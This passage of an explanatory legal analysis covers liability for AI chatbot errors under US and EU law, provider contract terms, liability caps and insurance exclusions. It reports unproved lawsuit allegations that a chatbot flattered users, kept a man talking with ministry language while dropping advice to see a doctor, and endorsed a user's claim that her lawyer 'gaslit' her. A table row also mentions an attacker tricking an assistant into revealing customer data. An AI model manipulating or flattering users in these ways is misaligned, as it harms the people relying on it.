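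Other judges had already disagreed about similar software. In the litigation over social media and children's mental health, a federal judge in California compared the platforms' faulty functions to faults in physical goods. A California state judge held that the platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In October 2026, OpenAI argued to a federal court in Florida that it is not, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports.

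Conway's test is hard to apply to a single false sentence. The flood customer could object to the content, because "flood damage is covered" was untrue, or to the design, because the assistant answered questions about exclusions without displaying the policy clause. A competent lawyer can redescribe almost any false answer as a design fault, and courts will have to decide when such a claim is really about content.

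Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

### The pastor and the blood clot

A lawsuit over health advice may test the line between content and design. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on July 22, 2026. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) sets out his allegations, which are unproved. In 2025 he consulted GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since retired, about recurrent dizzy spells, and the advice he got was to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the reply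 was that this was probably nothing dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that is usually a blood clot. His doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

Those two pieces of advice are content, much like the horseradish column. Other parts of the complaint concern the chatbot's behavior over time. Winters alleges that it at first told him to consult a medical professional, later stopped doing so, and used the language of Christian ministry to keep him talking. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering. If Winters can show that the chatbot tends to stop giving these reminders as conversations get longer, he will have a defect that engineers can reproduce and measure, whether or not any particular sentence was true.

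To prove causation, Winters would still have to show that he would have seen a doctor in time if the chatbot had kept reminding him. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Winters wants damages and an order making the chatbot end conversations when somebody needs immediate medical help. He also wants the court to pause OpenAI's specialised health product until outsiders have audited it.

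He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). This argument doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, but it raises the question of when general information becomes professional advice. A reply to a man who has uploaded his test results and described his pain looks far more like a consultation than a page on blood clots does.

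### Software under the revised EU directive

The EU has settled part of the question by legislation. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, so hosted models are included. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

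The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 rules still cover older products, although a substantial update to an existing model can count as a new product. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges would have to interpret the state's existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

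The directive has one test of defectiveness instead of the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it continues to learn after release.

A company that develops software counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on software somebody else made. An insurer that puts its brand on an assistant could therefore be a manufacturer, and the company that trained the model would be a component maker. If a defect in the model made the assistant defective, an injured person could claim the full amount from either company. The model's maker has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or the insurer's instructions. If a manufacturer is outside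 the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative.

Proving a defect inside a language model would be very hard without access to the developer's records. The directive deals with this in stages:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
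- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough for the claimant to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

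The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Few developers could use this defence for hallucination, which researchers have written about for years. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, but a liability cap between the insurer and the provider would still bind them both.

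According to one of the new directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", with the content of media files and e-books given as examples. An e-book with the horseradish misprint would therefore still fall outside the directive, as the newspaper fell outside the old one.

If an assistant gave the same advice, its provider could argue that information harmed the user, and that it does not matter whether a person or a program wrote it. The user could reply that a software malfunction caused the harm, because the system was supposed to produce accurate sentences and no one chose to publish that one. The user's argument seems stronger for a tool with a defined technical job, such as an app that calculates insulin doses, because calculating the dose is the app's whole function. For a general chatbot, the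 answer will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice decides a case.

### Why the flood customer still has no product claim

Even if a false answer can be a defect, the directive covers only certain losses suffered by individuals: death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. A company that has compensated an injured person, such as a health insurer, may take over that person's claim, but it cannot claim for its own losses.

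The table applies if the insurer's assistant is in the EU, if it also gives the customer, who lives above a bakery, wrong advice on draining a boiler, and if the courts treat such answers as software defects.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She scalds her hand | Yes | Personal injury |
| She loses three weeks' pay because of the burn | Yes | Financial loss that follows from an injury |
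| Hot water ruins her kitchen floor | Yes | Damage to private property |
| Water ruins the bakery's oven | No | Property in purely professional use |
| The bakery closes for a day | No | A business's lost income |
| She goes without flood cover and loses $39,500 | No | Pure economic loss |

Under another recital, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability under the directive. So a person could claim under the directive for a burnt hand worth $2,000, but not for a wrong answer that cost $39,500. The directive is about safety, and a policy summary that costs someone money is not unsafe in that sense, though the result seems odd from her point of view.

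### The American economic loss rule

American courts usually reach the same result through the economic loss rule, which bars most negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. Damage to the defective product itself counts as a financial loss. In 1986 the US Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered oil tankers recover in tort for faulty turbines that had damaged only themselves. The rule would not have barred a claim by a sailor injured by one of the turbines.

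One reason for the rule is that a buyer can bargain for a warranty, or pay less and accept the risk. Another is that financial losses can spread almost without limit. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade. The Supreme Court of California rejected their claims in 2019, partly because the businesses' suppliers had lost customers too, and the court saw no sensible place to cut off liability.

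Negligent misrepresentation is the main exception that matters for chatbots. In 1922 New York's highest court made a firm of public weighers compensate a buyer of beans because the firm had certified the wrong weight. The firm knew the buyer would use its certificate to work out the price. In 1931 the same court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender who had relied on their audit, because so many unknown people might do the same. The mushroom ruling cites similar later cases in which investors who relied on errors in financial publications, including the *Wall Street Journal*, could not recover their losses.

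The insurer's assistant was answering one existing customer about her own policy, so the insurer is like the bean weighers. Her negligent misrepresentation claim against the insurer could therefore survive the economic loss rule even though a product claim would not. State law varies, and some courts limit the exception to information supplied to guide business transactions. The provider is more like the newspaper, because it supplies a general system to a very large number of people it does not know.

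Product liability will not normally help a business that has only lost money. Suppose a distributor asks a hosted model about import duty, gets the wrong rate and underprices a shipment by $80,000. No one is hurt and nothing is damaged. The distributor can look for a promise in its contract with the provider, or try to show that the provider owed it a duty to be careful about this particular information.

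### An insurer sues over legal advice

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court over a purely financial loss that it attributes to someone else's use of ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it because she had signed a release. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, and she fired her lawyers. With its help, she then produced two lawsuits, more than 60 filings and a subpoena, including at least one citation to a case that did not exist.

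Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. The claim of intentional interference has an advantage because the economic loss rule generally does not protect someone who sets out to break up another's contract, but Nippon Life has to prove intent.

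Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to end the case, arguing that Nippon Life should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that predicts suitable sequences of words and cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that the company showed it in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. The court had not ruled on the motion when Kalish wrote in October.

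Kalish is a bit unfair to call OpenAI inconsistent for praising ChatGPT's legal work while describing it as a mere predictor of words, because a calculator is useful without intending anything. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a tool in Chicago conflicts more with its argument in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product. Nippon Life has noticed this, and argues that under product liability doctrine a company is responsible for its tool. That argument would not help it much, because its loss is the cost of dealing with Dela Torre's filings, and the Illinois Supreme Court applied the economic loss rule to defective products in 1982.

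For the licensing claim, Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 Illinois statute that bans corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. That law allowed Dela Torre to represent herself, but a friend without a licence who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly have broken it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates companies before anyone suffers harm. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A company that offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Axios reported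 in August 2026 that enforcement had begun.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Providers must manage risks, achieve suitable accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and in mid-August Axios described the high-risk rules as still to come. An assistant that only explains home insurance is not on the high-risk list, so an insurer that uses one mainly has to tell customers that it is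 a machine.

None of this gives the flood customer a right to compensation, because the Act leaves enforcement to regulators. But if a high-risk system failed to meet one of the Act's safety requirements and injured someone, the product directive's presumption of a defect could apply and help that person's claim.

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have made claims for purely financial loss easier in countries that already allow them, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

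A European flood-insurance customer would therefore depend on national law, which varies widely. French law in principle compensates financial loss caused by any careless act. The main German negligence rule covers harm to a person's body, property and similar rights, but not purely financial loss, so in Germany she would have to rely mainly on her contract with the insurer.

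## What contracts promise about accuracy, and who pays under them

An insurer that has compensated a customer for a model's wrong answer about floods will want the provider to share the cost. Tort law offers little help in recovering a purely financial loss, so the insurer has to rely mainly on what the provider promised when it sold access to the model. The large providers promise almost nothing about accuracy in their standard terms.

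### What the standard terms promise

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which the contract archive ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, Anthropic gives two warranties: that it has authority to make the agreement, and that doing so does not break its own corporate rules. It supplies the model and its output "as is", with whatever faults they have, and expressly declines to promise that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must evaluate whether the output suits its purpose, decide where a person should review it, and tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

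OpenAI promised slightly more in its Services Agreement of May 2025, which warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. That would help a customer if, for instance, a documented feature did not work. But OpenAI did not guarantee that content would be accurate, and it made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating it. A false sentence about floods would breach the warranty only if the documentation had made a promise about accuracy, and technical documentation mostly covers formats, settings and limits. A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), whose summary lists the same twelve-month cap on what a customer can recover.

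In its terms dated October 13, 2025, Google Cloud (2025) warrants that it has the authority to make the agreement and will comply with the law, but it makes no promises about content that customers obtain through its services. Its service-level agreements typically cover availability, so a model can meet a 99.9% target while misstating an insurance policy's flood exclusion.

In the version of its standard Customer Agreement used up to 2025, Microsoft warranted that online services would meet their service-level agreements, capped damages on subscriptions at twelve months' fees, and required customers to defend the company if their use of a product harmed someone else.

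| | Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google Cloud, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | Matches the documentation | Service-level agreements |
| Who must check output | Customer, who must also warn users | Customer | No express clause in the general terms |
| Cap on damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Same as OpenAI, but $5,000 for free services |
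| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, infringement of the other side's intellectual property |
| Excluded losses | Indirect loss, lost profits, goodwill | Indirect loss, lost profits | Indirect loss, lost profits, goodwill |
| Third-party claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
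| Third-party claims the customer covers | Its inputs and prohibited uses | Its applications, content and prohibited uses | Its applications, data and prohibited uses |

A business that buys its assistant from an integrator may get even less protection. The software company IPsoft tells customers that nobody has tested or verified the output of its AI features, and its indemnity does not cover intellectual property claims over that output. Some software vendors pass on the provider's terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that repeat Anthropic's warning about unchecked facts.

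### A $3 million loss and a $120,000 cap

Suppose the insurer pays its provider $120,000 a year. The assistant gives many customers the same wrong answer about floods, and 76 of them go without separate flood cover because of it. When the river floods, they lose $39,500 each, about $3 million in total, and the insurer pays all of it.

To recover anything under the contract, the insurer must first prove that the provider broke a promise. It would struggle to find one in Anthropic's terms, but under OpenAI's it could compare the assistant's behaviour with the documentation. It could also claim that the provider was negligent, but Anthropic's liability cap covers negligence too.

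The insurer must then show that its loss was direct, or it recovers nothing. Direct loss is what anyone would expect to follow from a breach, while indirect loss follows only because of the claimant's particular circumstances. The insurer would argue that compensating misled customers is the obvious result of selling a customer-service business a model that misstates documents. The provider would answer that it sold a general model, and that the insurer chose to use it to answer questions about cover.

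Even if the insurer wins both arguments, the cap limits what it can recover to $120,000. The insurer, or whichever company sold it liability insurance, must cover at least the other $2.88 million. The cap applies to the whole contract, not to each misled customer, so the insurer can recover only about $1,580 per flooded house.

An insurer could easily recover less. If it had launched the assistant four months before the wrong answers, its cap would be only $40,000, the amount it had paid by then. Switching to a model at half the price would eventually halve the cap too, but would not reduce the cost of a flood. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, so an insurer that connects its assistant to a trial version may have no claim.

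The cap is easy to defend from the provider's side. Paying for one flood would take 25 years of this customer's fees, and the provider cannot control how many people ask about rivers.

### When the customer has to pay the provider

A deployer may also have to indemnify the provider. OpenAI's May 2025 terms require its customers to defend it against claims related to their own applications or content, and to cover the damages and legal fees. The cap does not apply to this obligation. If the 76 customers sued OpenAI instead of the insurer, and a court ordered OpenAI to pay the $3 million, the insurer could have to reimburse all of it.

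Google Cloud's customers make a similar uncapped promise to cover claims arising from their applications and data. Anthropic asks for less, requiring its customers to cover claims related to inputs from them or their users, and to uses that break certain rules. Anthropic might still invoke the clause because the insurer's documents and its customer's question were both inputs. The insurer would reply that the claim concerned the output.

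The insurer does not have to cover every claim. Anthropic and Google both exclude claims to the extent that they arise from the indemnified company's own breach of the agreement, and some American courts are reluctant to make one business pay for another's carelessness unless the contract explicitly requires it. But the insurer's largest obligation has no limit, so an insurer that reads only the liability cap may wrongly think that it could owe the provider at most $120,000.

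### Why providers cover copyright claims

All four companies agree to cover intellectual property claims. If a newspaper sued the insurer because the assistant had reproduced an article, Anthropic would defend the insurer and pay any judgment, without a cap. Mondaq reports that Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, Google and others already offered such protection when Anthropic began to near the end of 2023. Google Cloud describes two indemnities, one for claims about the model's output and another for claims about the data Google used to train it.

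The usual conditions keep this promise narrow. Google Cloud limits it to a published list of services, which includes only generally available versions of Gemini models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, exclude cases where the customer should have known that the output was infringing, ignored OpenAI's safety features, or modified the text. They also exclude output that the customer has used in combination with other companies' products, which could matter for retrieval. If the assistant copied a passage from a brochure in the insurer's own collection, the insurer would probably have to handle a claim from the brochure's owner on its own.

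Providers don't protect customers against claims over false statements as they do against copyright claims, and the predictability of copyright claims doesn't seem to explain the difference. When most of the copyright promises appeared in 2023, no American court had decided whether a company could lawfully train a generative model on copyrighted books. Two years later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. A provider can measure how often its model makes mistakes, although it cannot know what each mistake will cost.

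That settlement also weakens the explanation that providers don't indemnify customers for false statements because the losses would be larger. The losses might be larger in a hospital or a bank, but a provider worried about the size of claims could offer a capped indemnity, and the standard terms don't include one.

The deployer's control over how the model is used is a better explanation. An insurer can compare an answer about floods with its own policy, even though the provider chose the training text and a deployer can't practically compare an answer with every published book. Where the insurer displays the answer and who reads it also affect whether it costs somebody $39,500. If the provider paid for false answers, the insurer would have less reason to check them.

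This explanation fails when the search finds the right page but the model misreads it, because the insurer cannot repair the model. A provider could offer an indemnity for only these errors, but somebody would have to reconstruct each conversation to find out whether the model, the search or an old document was at fault. Copyright indemnities also cost providers less than they seem to. Copyright owners who object to the training data would probably sue the provider anyway, so promising to defend customers as well may add little expense.

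### Rules for legal, medical and financial uses

Providers also restrict how customers may use their models, usually in a separate usage policy that forms part of the contract. Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 treats certain consumer-facing uses in law, healthcare, finance and insurance as high-risk. For these uses, a qualified professional must review advice or decisions before they reach the consumer, and the business must disclose that it uses AI.

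The insurance category includes decisions about coverage. The insurer would say that its assistant only explains policies and that the claims department decides what to pay. But a customer who gave up flood cover because of the assistant's explanation might see little difference between explaining coverage and deciding it. If the rule applies, the insurer cannot easily comply with it in live chat, which leaves no time for review.

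OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under the company's service terms, clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its output, use their own judgment about the patient, and not use it to analyse medical images. OpenAI describes the output of its financial products as information, not advice. Anyone who gives one of its agents access to an account is responsible for what the agent does there, and must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences. A customer whose agent cancelled her flood policy as a duplicate would have trouble recovering any resulting loss from OpenAI.

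Google Cloud prohibits "High-Risk Activities", which it has defined as those where a failure could be expected to cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. An answer about insurance cover probably falls outside that definition, but it is less clear whether advice on draining a boiler does. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended the restriction and the customer's matching indemnity to AI agents in October 2026.

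Suppose a company runs an advice app for tenants on Anthropic's model and skips the required review by a lawyer. If a tenant lost her home after following a false answer and sued Anthropic, the company would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, with no cap on the amount. Anthropic could also suspend the app. If a publisher sued the company over copied text, the company could lose its copyright indemnity to the extent that the claim arose from the breach. It would have had no protection against claims about false statements even if it had followed the review rule. But if the tenant sued the company itself, her lawyer could use the skipped review as evidence of carelessness.

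Leaving out the warning to users also breaches Anthropic's terms, and is probably an easier breach to commit, because a designer who removes a line of small print from a chat window may not know that the contract requires it.

### What large customers can negotiate

Customers that spend enough can negotiate the standard terms. Google Cloud's online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed an "offline variant", and an order form can override them. Large customers commonly ask for a higher liability cap, a service-level agreement, notice before a model changes, access to logs, and the right to test the system.

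The standard terms already require some notice of changes. Google promises 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement, or makes certain changes that would break customers' software. OpenAI's May 2025 terms require it to notify customers of an update that materially reduces what a service can do, and give customers who want to leave five business days to say so. An update that only changes how a model interprets flood exclusions in insurance policies might not require notice under either company's terms.

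If the insurer negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, it could recover up to $600,000, leaving $2.4 million of its loss uncovered. It would still have to prove a breach, so a higher cap is worth little without a warranty that the provider could break. The insurer might ask the provider to guarantee at least 495 correct answers on an agreed set of 500 questions, and to repeat the test after every change to the model. The provider would probably insist on controlling the instructions and documents during the test, since a bad document search could make its model fail.

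There is little evidence on how often customers win such terms, because most negotiated contracts are confidential. Surveys by World Commerce & Contracting, an association of contract professionals, have for years found that liability caps are among the terms companies negotiate most, but they do not show which side concedes. An analysis by the contract-rating firm TermScout, published by Stanford Law School in 2025, found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 38% capped the customer's, but those figures describe the vendors' terms before any bargaining.

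Government contracts show some of what a very large buyer can get. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers states that the company will not train models on their content without permission, but like the ordinary agreement, it leaves them solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. Google Cloud (2026) agrees to have disputes with British public bodies heard in English courts instead of those in Santa Clara County, California. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a provider may make concessions on data or courts more readily than on accuracy.

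### Where the law overrides the contract

California law governs Anthropic's standard contract with customers outside Europe. The state does not let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that this rule also bars contract terms that only limit the damages for wilful injury. Businesses can still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, so the insurer's $120,000 cap would probably be enforceable.

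Gross negligence lies between ordinary carelessness and deliberate harm. In California it means a lack of even slight care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. OpenAI's May 2025 terms remove the liability cap for gross negligence, and Anthropic's do not mention it. A provider is not grossly negligent merely because it knows that its model sometimes makes mistakes. An insurer would have a much stronger case for gross negligence if the provider's engineers had discovered that an update made the model omit exclusions from summaries of insurance policies, and released the update without telling anyone.

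English law gives judges more power over standard terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business generally cannot rely on its own standard terms to limit liability for a breach unless the limit is reasonable, and it can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Judges consider bargaining strength and whether insurance was available, and tend to hold large companies to the deals they made. German courts are stricter. They review standard terms even between businesses and don't allow a company to use them to exclude liability for gross negligence.

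However, a deployer may not benefit from either country's law, because the provider usually chooses which law applies. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the EU and the UK, and a single arbitrator in Dublin hears disputes. OpenAI also requires arbitration. Arbitration is normally private, so one insurer's dispute may not help the next insurer learn what these clauses mean.

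The cap binds only the companies that signed the contract, so the builder whom the assistant called bankrupt can sue the provider for the full value of his lost work. The insurer has promised to reimburse the provider, but that promise protects the provider only if the insurer can pay. The insurer cannot protect itself just by copying the provider's disclaimers into its website terms, because unfair terms do not bind consumers under UK and EU law.

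### Accuracy claims in advertising

A salesperson might tell the insurer that a model answers 99.9% of insurance questions correctly. Under Google Cloud's terms, the customer agrees that it has not relied on any statement outside the agreement, even one made negligently, so the insurer would be unlikely to win a lawsuit over that figure unless someone had lied. Such agreements don't bind regulators, who can take action over the accuracy claim.

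In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over the accuracy figures it advertised. Pieces sold hospitals software that used generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment for medical staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty. Under the settlement, if it advertises such figures, it must either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor support them. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

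A rate that low is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. The figure is even harder for a hospital to assess because someone has to decide which errors count as "severe". A hospital that bought the software partly because of this number could ask Pieces to warrant it in the contract, with "severe" defined, and the reply would suggest how confident Pieces is in the figure.

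The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims about accuracy. In 2025 it issued an order against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest providers, over possible violations of consumer protection law. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received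 similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

The commission is investigating and has made no finding against either company. The reported demands concern safety and privacy more than error rates. Even a finding of deception would not change the insurer's contract or refund its $2.88 million. It might give the insurer evidence that a provider had knowingly overstated what its model could do, and fraud is one of the few claims that a liability cap cannot limit.

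## Which losses insurers cover and which they exclude

The home insurer's assistant misled 76 customers about floods, and the provider's liability cap leaves the home insurer at least $2.88 million short. The home insurer will now claim on its own liability insurance, and its liability insurer, a separate company, will decide whether to pay. A liability policy pays damages that the policyholder owes to other people, and usually its legal costs, up to a limit. The policyholder pays the first part of each claim, called the retention. An endorsement is an attached page that changes the policy's standard wording, often by adding an exclusion.

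### Which policy covers which mistake

Businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of claim. Under commercial general liability insurance, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM, traditionally includes defamation, invasion of privacy and misuse of someone's advertising ideas. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), pays when bad advice or careless work costs somebody money. Cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches, and directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims over how executives ran the company.

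| What goes wrong | Loss | Policy most likely to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant explains wrongly how to drain a boiler | A scalded hand and a ruined kitchen floor | General liability, Coverage A |
| It calls a solvent builder bankrupt | The builder's lost work | General liability, Coverage B |
| It tells a customer that she has flood cover | $39,500 in missing insurance money | E&O |
| An attacker tricks it into revealing customers' details | The cost of notifying them, and their claims | Cyber |
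| Directors tell investors that it never makes mistakes | Shareholders' losses when the share price falls | D&O |

There are gaps between these policies. Many general liability policies exclude professional services and many E&O policies exclude bodily injury, so each insurer might argue that the other policy covers the scalded hand. The standard Coverage B also excludes defamation by internet search companies, so a search company needs different insurance for a false accusation in its results.

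Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, not on the technology involved. A customer's lawyer may therefore affect which policy pays by choosing what to allege. Even insurers are reluctant to say in advance which policy that will be. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL described four AI losses, including a defective output that harms a third party, and said that each engages different policies, but did not say which ones.

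The home insurer also needs to know how its E&O policy counts claims. With a $5 million limit and a $50,000 retention per claim, the policy would pay about $2.95 million if all 76 customers' losses counted as one claim with one cause. If they counted as 76 claims, it would pay nothing, because each customer's $39,500 loss is below the retention.

### Silent cover

An E&O policy may cover negligent advice without mentioning how the policyholder produced it. Insurers call this silent cover because the policy neither expressly covers nor excludes losses from AI. The home insurer would argue that E&O insurance is meant to cover careless statements to customers. Its liability insurer might reply that the policy covers mistakes by staff, and that no member of staff wrote the statement. American courts usually resolve a real ambiguity against the insurer that chose the wording, so the home insurer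 would have a decent case, but it might wait a long time to be paid.

*RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes a report by RAND, a research institute, that examined insurers' filings with regulators. RAND found that some insurers exclude AI losses and some expressly cover them. It inferred that the rest, who make up most of the market, have taken no position.

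Policies that don't mention AI are also a problem for insurers, who may owe money for a risk they never charged for. Insurers had the same problem with hacking. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the Lloyd's of London insurance market required property insurers to state whether they covered cyber losses. The paper argues that AI is harder to classify because it may be the cause of a loss, the tool somebody used, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

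*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. Rosanes notes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC sells specialist AI insurance and would benefit if businesses stopped relying on silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI.

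### The three ISO endorsements

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
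| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

The last of these policies covers harm from goods after their sale and from work after its completion. If a contractor used a language model to calculate the size of a balcony beam and the balcony fell a year later, CG 35 08 could remove the contractor's cover for the collapse.

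Each form excludes the listed injuries from coverage if they arise out of generative AI, defined as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video and code (wording reprinted in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk based this definition on ones from government sources and American insurance regulators.

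A chatbot that only displays replies written by staff would probably fall outside this definition, because nobody trained it on data. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word fits the definition, and an insurer could argue that a spam filter does too, because labeling an email as spam is a "response".

PropertyCasualty360 describes the forms as clarifying that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI, but it also says that attaching one will generally reduce cover, because the standard policy did not exclude generative AI. A business whose policy lacks the endorsement could cite the second point in court and argue that it is still covered, because the insurer could have excluded AI but didn't.

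### How far "arising out of" reaches

Many American courts require only a loose causal link for one thing to "arise out of" another, although they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI is only one factor in a loss. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the whole claim.

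An exclusion for injuries arising out of AI should have some limit. If an employee writes dangerously wrong boiler instructions, uses a chatbot only to correct the spelling, and someone is burned following them, the burn would have happened without the chatbot. It is hard to see how that injury arises out of AI.

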